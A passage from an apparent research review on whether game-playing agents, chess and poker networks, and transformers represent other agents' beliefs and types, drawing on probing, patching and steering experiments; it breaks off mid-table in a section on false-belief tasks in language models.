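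A single round reveals only one of the opponent's choices, so the network must have combined information from several rounds. It might still have stored only a list of recent moves, from which the probe then computed the opponent's strategy. That seems unlikely for all of these opponents, because a probe that takes a weighted sum of single moves can't easily detect how one move depends on another.

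The researchers then changed the hidden state s to

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws)

The rows of W are the probe's directions, made perpendicular to one another, and ĉ holds the coordinates typical of a different opponent. The formula sets the state's coordinates along those directions to ĉ and leaves everything perpendicular to the directions unchanged. None of the directions fed directly into the network's choice of move, so any effect on play had to be indirect. After the change, the network's reward fell to the level of random play.

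This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that an agent uses what it stores about an opponent, but the lower reward has two possible explanations. Suppose the opponent always shows heads, and the researchers move the network's state to the region for an opponent that alternates between heads and tails. If the network now models an alternating opponent, it should alternate too and win half of the rounds. But it may also win half of the rounds by playing erratically because the change merely disrupted its memory.

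The sequence of moves would distinguish these cases, but Ostrow and colleagues report only the reward and the probe's accuracy. They also don't report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, which would show how easily any disturbance ruins the network's play.

Good play against the opponent that exploits biases can't show that the network represents what the opponent expects. This opponent forms expectations about the network, so a second-order belief could in principle help, but the best defence is to choose at random, which requires no such belief.

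The network also did well against opponents that were not in its training. Ostrow and colleagues tested it against 193 of them, and for 129 its hidden state settled close to the state it reached against some opponent from training. The network seems to have treated most new opponents like ones from training.

### A belief that didn't change the agent's route

A smaller experiment shows that a probe can work well while the matching intervention fails. It builds on a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single agent pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found directions in a network that encoded where the agent planned to move and where it planned to push boxes. By adding these directions to the hidden state, they could make the agent form and carry out a worse plan.

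In a 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao tried the method on two agents in a small grid with three corridors. Each agent had a private goal at the end of one corridor, and they lost reward if they collided. Cao fitted a linear probe to one agent's hidden state to predict which corridor the other would take. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

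Cao then added the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's hidden state during a live episode. Letting the episode continue matters because one changed action alters everything that follows, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour stayed the same. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, 1.35 times as much.

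Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor differs from the directions the policy uses. That is plausible, but the agent may also have had little use for the information. If it can usually just head for its own goal, it has no reason to change course when its estimate of the partner's goal changes. The probe could also have succeeded if the network only tracked the partner's position, because the partner may already be at or near its corridor by the fifth step. Cao didn't run the probe on the raw observations to check this.

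Both agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. An agent might predict its partner's actions from what it would do in the partner's place, and it could then fail with a partner that behaved differently.

Cao ran into a different problem when trying to extend the work to Overcooked, because the ready-made agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. The Sokoban network keeps a separate part of its hidden state for each square of the board, so a researcher can change what it represents at one location. Adding a direction associated with dishes in the Overcooked agents lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell whether this had changed the agent's representation of where a dish was, who was holding it, or something unrelated.

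### When training produces a partner model

Of the conditions that may lead agents to represent their partners, training with varied partners has the most support. Agents that always train with the same partners can learn a fixed division of labour, as the landmark agents did, and never need to find out who they are playing with. The agents that adapted best in Overcooked and matching pennies had trained with many different partners or opponents.

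Variety isn't enough if the agent can do well by ignoring its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues slowed their ego agent down for this reason. At higher speeds, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities, and at lower speeds, it had trouble learning a good policy at all. Cao ran into an extreme version of the problem when considering Sokoban levels designed for one player, where one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner.

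Memory determines what kind of model an agent can form. The landmark agents had no memory, so they could represent only what the current positions implied about the others' targets. Modeling a partner's speed or an opponent's strategy requires memory, because these become apparent only over many steps.

Some recent work trains agents to model their partners explicitly, rather than relying on reward alone to produce a partner model. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds a component that learns to predict the partner's intention. In a version of Overcooked where the agent sees only nearby squares and often loses sight of its partner, this agent did better than the agents it was compared with. This suggests that explicit prediction helps when observations are poor, but we can't tell from the scores what the comparison agents' hidden states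 contained.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests for partner models without a probe. The agent predicts the next state of a kitchen game, and the researchers use the partner's predicted position to infer which action the agent expects. Accurate predictions could still come from general knowledge of the game, since any cook standing at the pot with an onion will nearly always put it in. The predictions are therefore informative when two partners would act differently in the same situation.

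## Do chess and poker networks represent the other player?

A chess or poker network may hold information about the state of the game, about how a strong player would reply, or about the particular opponent it faces, such as how often that opponent bluffs or which cards they hold. Only the last is a model of an individual. To tell them apart, a researcher can change the opponent while keeping the position fixed, which should change only the information about the opponent.

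The evidence is clearest for the state of the game. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million chess games written out as text, without telling them the rules. Linear probes on the larger model identified what stood on each square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen also subtracted the probe's direction for a piece from the hidden state to "delete" that piece, which raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without it from 40.5% to 92%. The model therefore computes the position and uses it, but these results don't show that it represents the other player, because the position is the same whoever is playing.

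### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search program that tries out lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move after processing the position once. They asked whether it represents future moves. If it does, it might also represent the opponent's reply.

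The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final vectors of the move's starting and ending squares. The researchers therefore guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares where those moves start and end.

They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network found hard. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Most of the experiments concern the square where this follow-up move by the rook lands.

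The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then patched hidden states from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. Patching the follow-up move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

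They next looked at attention heads, which carry information between squares in this network. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer lines, they took the heads that match the follow-up's piece type and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests that these heads help compute what the piece will do after it lands.

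Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square y from the first move's landing square t:

P(y | t) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c)

Here h_y and h_t are the hidden states of the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

### Where the opponent's reply enters

These results concern Leela's own moves. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply, which comes between them, had no comparable effect. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that just moved, so the reply lands on the same square as the first move and patching can't separate the two. In the other puzzles, the effect of patching the reply's square still didn't stand out.

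Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the opponent's reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they had discarded puzzles in which the small network gave it a probability below 50%. That filter also removed many positions in which Leela would have to consider several replies. Second, patching may be the wrong test. If a patch erases the opponent's best defence, the winning move looks at least as good as before, so its log odds needn't fall even if the network does represent the reply.

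Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines and found traces of Leela's moves up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The opponent's replies again had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves. Probes could read information about these replies from the hidden states, but there is little evidence that Leela uses it.

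Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares its own options, though nobody has shown that it compares the opponent's.

There is more direct evidence that the opponent's defences affect Leela's choice of move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network down into sparse features and found one that marks squares defended by an enemy rook along its row. In one position, White's queen could checkmate by capturing on h7, which the rook didn't defend. Copying the feature's activity onto h7 cut the probability of this capture from 28.8% to 9.3%. This was a case study of one position. The feature would also be the same against any opponent,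 because the squares a rook defends follow from the board and the rules.

Leela can represent a winning line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, and a probe could recover the follow-up in up to 79% of cases. When the researchers steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles, so a general caution about threats had apparently overridden the winning line.

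None of these look-ahead experiments could have found a model of an individual opponent. Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned Leela to take only the current position as input, and Cruz used the same version. If two opponents with different habits reach the same position, the network's input is identical.

### Why self-play gives little reason to represent an individual

Leela's training data come from games that the engine played against itself, so the opponent is always a version of Leela. The formula for the value of knowing an opponent's type then has essentially one type, which makes that value zero. Sandmann and colleagues explain that a search guided by a Leela network chooses each move, and that training adjusts the network to predict how often the search visited each move. Because the search evaluates moves against good replies, training also doesn't reward a trap that only a weak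 player would fall into.

Self-play in poker does reward inferring the opponent's hidden cards, but even this doesn't require a model of the individual. Let c be the opponent's cards, a the bets they have made and θ their strategy. By Bayes' rule,

P(c | a, θ) ∝ P(c) P(a | c, θ)

In self-play, the opponent's strategy θ is roughly the agent's own, so a network can learn one fixed mapping from bets to likely cards. Against varied opponents, the same bet can imply different cards depending on who makes it. Suppose half of all hands are strong and an opponent always raises with a strong one. If the opponent also raises with 10% of weak hands, a raise has a 91% chance of coming from a strong hand. If they raise with 90% of weak hands, the chance falls to 53%.

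An agent that meets both kinds of opponent should estimate θ from earlier hands. Leading equilibrium agents can't do this because they discard all earlier hands (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026, *AlphaExploitem*).

### Player skill in a chess language model

Estimating the players' skill can help a network trained on human games predict moves, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen therefore tested whether the chess language models estimate skill. He trained a probe on positions between turns 25 and 35 to predict White's Elo rating, a measure of skill that rises as a player wins. The probe was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network did nearly as well, with an error of 215, because most of the players had similar ratings.

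Karvonen then switched to the easier task of classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

To test whether this information affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's hidden states over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. The models then played the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish with this "skill vector" added, subtracted or left out. Some games began from a position reached by 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

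| Model and starting board | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller model, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger model, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller model, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Although it affects the model's moves, the direction doesn't necessarily represent the opponent. In training, the model predicted both sides' moves and had no opponent. Its skill estimate describes the people whose moves it was predicting. When it plays Stockfish, it continues the game as a person of that skill would, so the same estimate sets the strength of its own play.

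The results on random boards support this reading. The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, and the model played badly in them. A model that imitates the players would play badly here because random moves make both players look weak, whereas an agent that had only judged its opponent weak would have no reason to play worse itself.

The model might still keep separate estimates of White's and Black's skill, but these experiments can't show it. Chess sites usually pair people with similar ratings, so a probe for White's skill could succeed by detecting Black's. A better test would use games between a strong and a weak player, and fit a separate probe for each side. If the model keeps separate estimates, changing only its estimate of the opponent's skill should alter its predictions of the opponent's moves and leave its own playing strength roughly unchanged.

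Skill is also a setting in Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players at a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2 in positions where it blundered at low ratings but played the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the network's final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Evidently, Maia-2 still represents the threats at low ratings but doesn't act on them.

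The rating also changes which parts of such a network matter. Litman (2026) found in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the attention heads that influenced forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper when Maia-3 was given a rating of 2500 instead of 700.

Maia-2 has separate inputs for the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, but Jiao and colleagues always set both to the same value. Varying the opponent's rating alone would show whether the network plays differently against weaker opponents.

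### Hidden cards in a poker transformer

In poker, information about an opponent includes their cards as well as their habits. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style transformer on over two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning and acted on those estimates according to randomly chosen tendencies, such as how often they bluffed. The transformer learned to fill in missing parts of the written record of each hand.

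The researchers first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a small neural network about 98%. Rank follows from the player's own cards and the shared cards on the table, so it is part of the game state. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also give reason to suspect that the neural network probe worked out part of the answer itself. It did best in the earliest layers, where the hidden state is still close to the input, and the researchers report no comparison with an untrained network.

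They also probed for equity, a player's chance of winning the hand, after hiding everyone else's cards. A nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values, so they explained about 35% of the variation. Equity depends on the opponents' cards, but a player's own cards and the shared ones are enough for a rough estimate, since a pair of aces is strong against nearly any hand. The result therefore doesn't by itself show a belief about the opponents. To test for such a belief, the researchers could have kept the player's own cards and the shared ones fixed, varied only the opponents' bets and checked whether the decoded equity changed.

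In an appendix, Kamel and colleagues argue that predicting poker well requires a belief about which cards the opponents hold. They describe probes for this belief and causal edits along the probes' directions, but report no results for either. Their study therefore doesn't show that the network infers opponents' cards or that it uses what the probes decoded.

Learning players' habits also had little benefit with this data, because each simulated player's tendencies changed from one hand to the next, and a single hand included only a few of that player's actions.

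### Poker agents trained to exploit weak players

Two poker agents from 2026 learned from many hands against the same opponent. Both play Leduc hold'em, a small game with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting, where researchers can calculate the equilibrium and the best response to any fixed strategy. Stakes are measured in big blinds, the standard unit of betting.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gave an agent a separate output for predicting the opponent's next action. The agent's inputs include running counts of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. The agent first learned to make these predictions while playing the equilibrium strategy. It then learned to move towards the best response, deviating further from equilibrium against opponents with larger weaknesses.

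Against 12 new opponents, the agent won an average of 0.106 more big blinds per hand than the equilibrium strategy. About two thirds of the total gain came from one opponent who raised wildly. Training that put less weight on predicting the opponent reduced the average gain to 0.061, though the researchers measured this version less thoroughly.

This agent has information about its opponent by design, since a program counts the opponent's actions for it, but it doesn't always use that information well. Against an opponent who called somewhat too often, it earned 0.171 less than the equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against players who rarely fold, even though its inputs included how often they folded.

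Murgoci and colleagues relied more on the network, giving their agent a record of every action and revealed card from earlier hands. One part of the network summarises each hand, and another combines the summaries. The agent trained against strong versions of itself, older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. To test how much the record mattered, the researchers hid it from the trained agent. They repeated the test in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand.

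| Game and opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, hiding the record of past hands cut the agent's winnings by about half. The agent then did about as well as one trained without access to past hands, so hiding the record probably didn't just disrupt its play. This is good evidence that the agent uses information about particular opponents. It isn't evidence either way about second-order beliefs, because nearly all the flawed players follow fixed strategies and form no expectations about the agent.

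Murgoci and colleagues didn't probe the network's combined summary of past hands, which could hold anything from a count of raises to a detailed estimate of the opponent's strategy. A researcher could patch in the summary from a match against a cautious player while the agent faces a reckless one. If the summary works as an opponent model, the agent should fold to raises it would otherwise call.

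## Do transformers keep a separate belief about each agent they observe?

Small transformers that learn to predict several interacting agents keep a nearly separate belief about each agent, provided they see everyone's actions. With simple artificial agents, researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after every action and compare that with the network's hidden states. In poker, by contrast, it is hard to say exactly what a network should believe about its opponents.

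### Why prediction calls for a belief

A source could repeat a three-step pattern: a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next, so each step has probability 1/3 and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Suppose the observer then sees a 1 followed by a 0. If the 1 was the fixed one, the 0 was the random digit, and another 0 comes next. If the 1 was the random digit, the 0 was the fixed one, and a 1 comes next. These two cases are equally likely, so the forecast is still half and half, but the observer now knows that if the next digit is 0, a 1 must follow it. An observer who had seen only that last 0 would give a 1 a probability of 2/3. Someone who kept only the current forecast could not tell these two situations apart.

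A source with unseen internal states is called a hidden Markov model. Let b(s) be the observer's probability that the source is in state s, and T(x, s′ | s) the probability that a source in state s emits x and moves to s′. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_s b(s) T(x, s′ | s)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This belief contains everything the past reveals about the future.

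In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol form such beliefs. One source of symbols, Mess3, has three internal states, so every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-number hidden state to the triangle reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre.

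For Mess3, the belief and the forecast of the next symbol carry the same information, so probing can't show which of them the network stores. A second source produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Many different beliefs about this source give the same forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation explained. A probe could recover these beliefs only from the hidden states of all layers combined.

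They didn't test whether the network performs the Bayesian update itself. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* reports evidence that, in single-layer transformers, the attention layer carries out a restricted version of the update, processing many past symbols in parallel.

This kind of belief can also include an opponent's type. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai started with the problem of working out which of two coins is in use, which is the same problem that biased opponents pose in matching pennies. They then trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 sources. A linear probe recovered the ideal belief about which source was active and what state it was in with an R² of 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network.

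### Why the beliefs can stay separate

The observer may also watch two agents, T and U, that respond to each other. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent as a transducer, an automaton that responds to each input by producing an output and updating a private memory, both with fixed probabilities. T receives U's action x and answers with y, then U receives y and answers with its next x, and so on.

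The observer sees the actions but not the memories. Let r be T's memory and s be U's. When the observer sees x and y, the two beliefs change as follows:

b_T′(r′) ∝ Σ_r b_T(r) T(y, r′ | x, r)

b_U′(s′, x′) ∝ Σ_s b_U(s, x) U(x′, s′ | y, s)

The belief about U also covers x′, the action that U has already chosen but the observer hasn't yet seen.

Each sum involves only one agent's memory. The agents influence each other only through the actions x and y, which the observer knows. Given those actions, learning T's memory would reveal nothing more about U's. The joint belief therefore remains a product, b_T(r) × b_U(s, x), if it starts as one.

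That starting condition can fail in real games. In poker, two opponents can't both hold the ace of spades, so an observer's beliefs about their hands are linked from the deal onwards.

Keeping a separate belief about each agent takes far fewer numbers than keeping a single belief about all of them. A belief over k possibilities takes k − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1. If each agent has three memory states and three possible pending actions, it has nine combined states. A single belief about N such agents covers 9^N combinations and takes 9^N − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take 8 per agent, or 8N in total.

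| Agents | One joint belief | One belief per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 728 | 24 |
| 4 | 6,560 | 32 |
| 5 | 59,048 | 40 |

Nothing is lost, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives back the joint one.

Networks seem to favour separate beliefs even when they have room for a joint one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes into one stream of symbols, without telling the network that there were five. A joint belief would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would need 10 in total. In the trained network, 11 principal components (the directions along which the hidden states vary most) accounted for 95% of the variation, whereas a joint belief would need 135. Results were similar for networks with 480-dimensional hidden states, which could have held the whole joint belief.

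They then replaced some symbols with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes and makes separate beliefs less accurate. The networks still came to use about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and used more only later. Training seems to favour separate beliefs at first, even when they make predictions worse.

Those processes either ran independently or formed a chain in which each influenced the next. Ehrlich and colleagues extended the experiments to agents that influence each other.

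### What the trained networks hold

The main experiment trained a four-layer transformer with a hidden state of 120 numbers to predict sequences of eight action pairs from two agents, one with three memory states and one with two. By the end of training, the transformer's predictions were almost as good as an ideal observer's.

A linear probe on the last layer recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. This figure is less impressive given that probes already reached at least 0.83 before any training when the researchers swapped the agents' roles. But the probes' unexplained variation fell by a factor of 40 to 280 during training, while probes for shuffled beliefs stayed near zero accuracy throughout.

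To find out whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one and left the other alone. This is a form of activation patching: they took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and added the corresponding change to the hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast for the new pair of beliefs. They scored each edit by

1 − D(edited forecast, target) / D(original forecast, target)

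where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the edit achieved nothing and 1 means it produced exactly the right forecast. The edits scored about 0.98 for either agent. (The researchers left out cases where the original and target forecasts were nearly identical.)

Partial edits also worked. When the researchers moved a belief halfway towards its replacement, the network's forecast was at least 16 times closer to the ideal forecast for the halfway belief than to the forecast for either the original belief or its replacement. The network therefore responds to the belief as a quantity, and hasn't just memorised a forecast for each belief from training.

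To edit the beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues had to fit a map from beliefs to hidden states, because reversing the probe, which maps hidden states to beliefs, didn't work well. They suspect that probes sometimes find minor directions in the hidden states that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. Cao gave much the same explanation for the failed intervention in the corridor game, and Ehrlich and colleagues' result makes it more plausible.

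Steering worked less well for some agents. One type has two memory states and emits a 1 only when its memory resets. When this agent was paired with a Mess3 agent, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap between the forecast and the target in three of the four cases. In the fourth, editing the belief about the Mess3 agent left the forecast 41% further from the target than no edit. When the edit was prevented from changing the other agent's encoding, it still closed only 14% of the gap. Overlap between the two encodings doesn't explain the failures, and the researchers leave the cause open.

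### From two agents to five

To see whether the saving grows with the number of agents, Ehrlich and colleagues built a game of telephone in which each agent's action becomes the next agent's input. The agents have the nine joint states described above.

A network 120 numbers wide couldn't hold all 728 dimensions of a joint belief about three agents. A fairer comparison uses the number of principal components needed to cover 95% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs, which vary much more along some directions than others. A joint belief needs 19 components with three agents, 52 with four and 124 with five, so the networks had room for the first two. In all three cases, though, the number of components they used was within one of what separate beliefs need.

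This compactness may come partly from the forecasting task. The joint probability of the agents' next actions is a product with one factor per agent, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent. A transformer's last layer feeds almost directly into these logarithms. Any network that forecasts well could therefore show a separate contribution for each agent in its last layer, even if it mixed the agents together in earlier layers.

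The patching experiments are similarly limited because they also changed the hidden state after the last layer. They show that the forecast depends on the stored belief about each agent, but they don't show that the network carries this belief forward and updates it. Repeating both tests in the middle layers would help, especially since probes found most of the structure after the first two layers.

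### When one agent's actions are out of sight

Separate beliefs are enough only if the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. Suppose U always shows heads or always shows tails, and T either copies U's coin or shows the opposite, with all four combinations equally likely. An observer who sees both coins immediately learns which type each agent is.

An observer who sees only T show heads has two possibilities left: U shows heads and T copies, or U shows tails and T does the opposite. For each agent considered alone, both types are still equally likely. Multiplying these separate beliefs would bring back all four combinations and give T's next coin an even chance of being heads, when it is certain to be heads, so the observer has to remember which types go together.

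Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with agents that each have five memory states and three actions. For an observer who sees both agents' actions, eight dimensions cover 95% of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Hiding either agent's actions raises the number of dimensions needed to about 22, even though the observer receives less information.

Networks trained on five random versions of the process needed 16 components on average when both agents were visible. With one agent out of sight, they needed 27 or 28, depending on which agent it was. The number rose in all ten comparisons, though once by only two components. At a threshold of 80% instead of 95%, there was no consistent difference. The networks used about twice as many components as the fully visible process requires, so the count includes more than beliefs.

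This matters in many realistic settings, where agents send private messages or act out of view. A researcher who looked only for a separate belief about each agent could miss what the network encodes about how the agents are connected.

### Any pair of variables can pass for two agents

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process producing two sequences can be written as two agents interacting in a feedback loop. So even if a network's hidden states split neatly into two parts, the network may not represent two separate agents.

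The proof rests on the chain rule of probability. At each step,

P(x_t, y_t | past) = P(y_t | past) × P(x_t | y_t, past)

The first factor defines an agent that chooses y after seeing the past. The second defines an agent that sees y and then chooses x. Together they reproduce the original process exactly, whatever generated it.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports whether each number is odd or even and whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Two imaginary agents could produce reports with the same probabilities. The first picks odd or even with equal probability, and the second hears the answer and picks low with probability 2/3 after "odd" and 1/3 after "even". An observer therefore couldn't tell from the reports that they came from a single die. The split into two agents isn't unique either, since the agent that picks low or high could equally well go first.

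The theorem guarantees that every process can be split into modules, but only if feedback between the modules is allowed. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) studies splits in which the modules influence each other in one direction only. Not every process can be split this way, so finding such a split gives us information about the process that the existence of a split with feedback does not.

Some splits are still more useful than others. In the general proof, each imaginary agent may have to remember the entire past, which saves no space. An observer of the die needs no belief, so adding two agents only adds complexity. Ehrlich and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't determine where one agent ends and another begins, and that their dimension count shows only whether a particular split is useful.

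Even a compact split doesn't have to correspond to agents. The five processes that the networks separated into ten dimensions weren't agents. Two slowly changing properties of one player, such as mood and remaining money, might separate in the same way. We know the two parts stand for agents in Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments because the researchers built the agents and fitted the probes to the agents' memories.

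A researcher would need further evidence for a network trained on other data. They could pair a familiar agent with new partners and check whether the same part of the hidden state still tracks that agent. There would be no reason to expect this if the split between agents were an arbitrary mathematical one.

### Larger models, and players instead of observers

All of these networks were small and trained directly on artificial sequences. Pretrained language models also form such beliefs, at least about a single source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief moved the models' forecasts towards what that belief implies,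 while inserting a random one did not. The researchers chose sources with low randomness and distinctive belief patterns, and left sources with several parts to future work.

The fit is much weaker in ordinary-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while an unseen variable with eight values nudged its choice of words. The variable moved only between neighbouring values on a ring. A probe recovered the belief about the variable held by a small transformer trained on this text with an R² of 0.49. For a transformer trained on text in which the variable could jump to any value, the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current value from the words rather than knowing how the variable moves.

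In real text, nobody knows the correct belief at each word, whether about the topic or about what a character thinks. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together behave like a belief over three or more possibilities. Of 13 candidates, five predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than their best single feature did on at least one set of examples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. The steering results were less convincing, because the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. Only one group, which seemed to track grammatical person, did well on both tests. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

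A network trained to predict agents' behavior benefits from any detail that improves its forecasts, but a network that plays against those agents may have no use for that detail. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best move whatever the other player does. Ehrlich and colleagues' transformer only observes the interaction and receives no reward from it. The agents it observes are also simple automata with no expectations about each other, so it can predict them perfectly without any second-order beliefs.

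## How do language models track what a character in a story believes?

Language models answer simple questions about a character's belief by retrieving the events that the character saw or took part in, and they do this after reading the question. Researchers have traced this process in several open models by changing hidden states and checking how the answers changed. Few studies of game-playing agents have run this kind of test. However, the stories usually state explicitly who saw what, and there is much less evidence on beliefs about beliefs.

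### The false-belief task

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While Noor isn't looking, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. What does Noor believe the pitcher contains? The answer is oat milk, although the pitcher now contains almond milk.

This is a false-belief task, which psychologists have used since the 1980s to test whether children can separate what another person believes from what is true. In the matching true-belief story, Noor sees the swap, so the correct answer is almond milk. Researchers need both versions because a model that always names the real contents gets every true-belief story right and every false-belief story wrong.

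A model could pass both versions without representing a mind, so *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes control stories, such as one about a printed bus schedule that is out of date. A schedule has no beliefs, but the model still has to separate the printed time from the time the bus leaves, much as it separates Noor's belief about the milk from the truth.

### Reading and steering a character's belief

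Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They gave each model a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head to predict whether the character believes the statement, and whether a reader who knows everything would believe it.

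In Mistral, the best head identified the reader's view with 97.8% accuracy. For the character's view, most heads were near chance (50%), and the best reached 78.3%.

Even the lower figure suggests that the network computed the character's belief. Whether a statement matches Noor's belief depends on the combination of whether it names the real contents and whether Noor saw the swap. If the network only stored these two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right. It would score 75%, with all its errors in either the true-belief or the false-belief stories. The best head did about equally well on both types of story, at 80.7% and 76.2%. However, Zhu and colleagues report no results for an untrained network.

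They then steered the most informative heads while the model chose between two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" means the model got both versions of a story right.

| Model and steering direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
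| Mistral, "false for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
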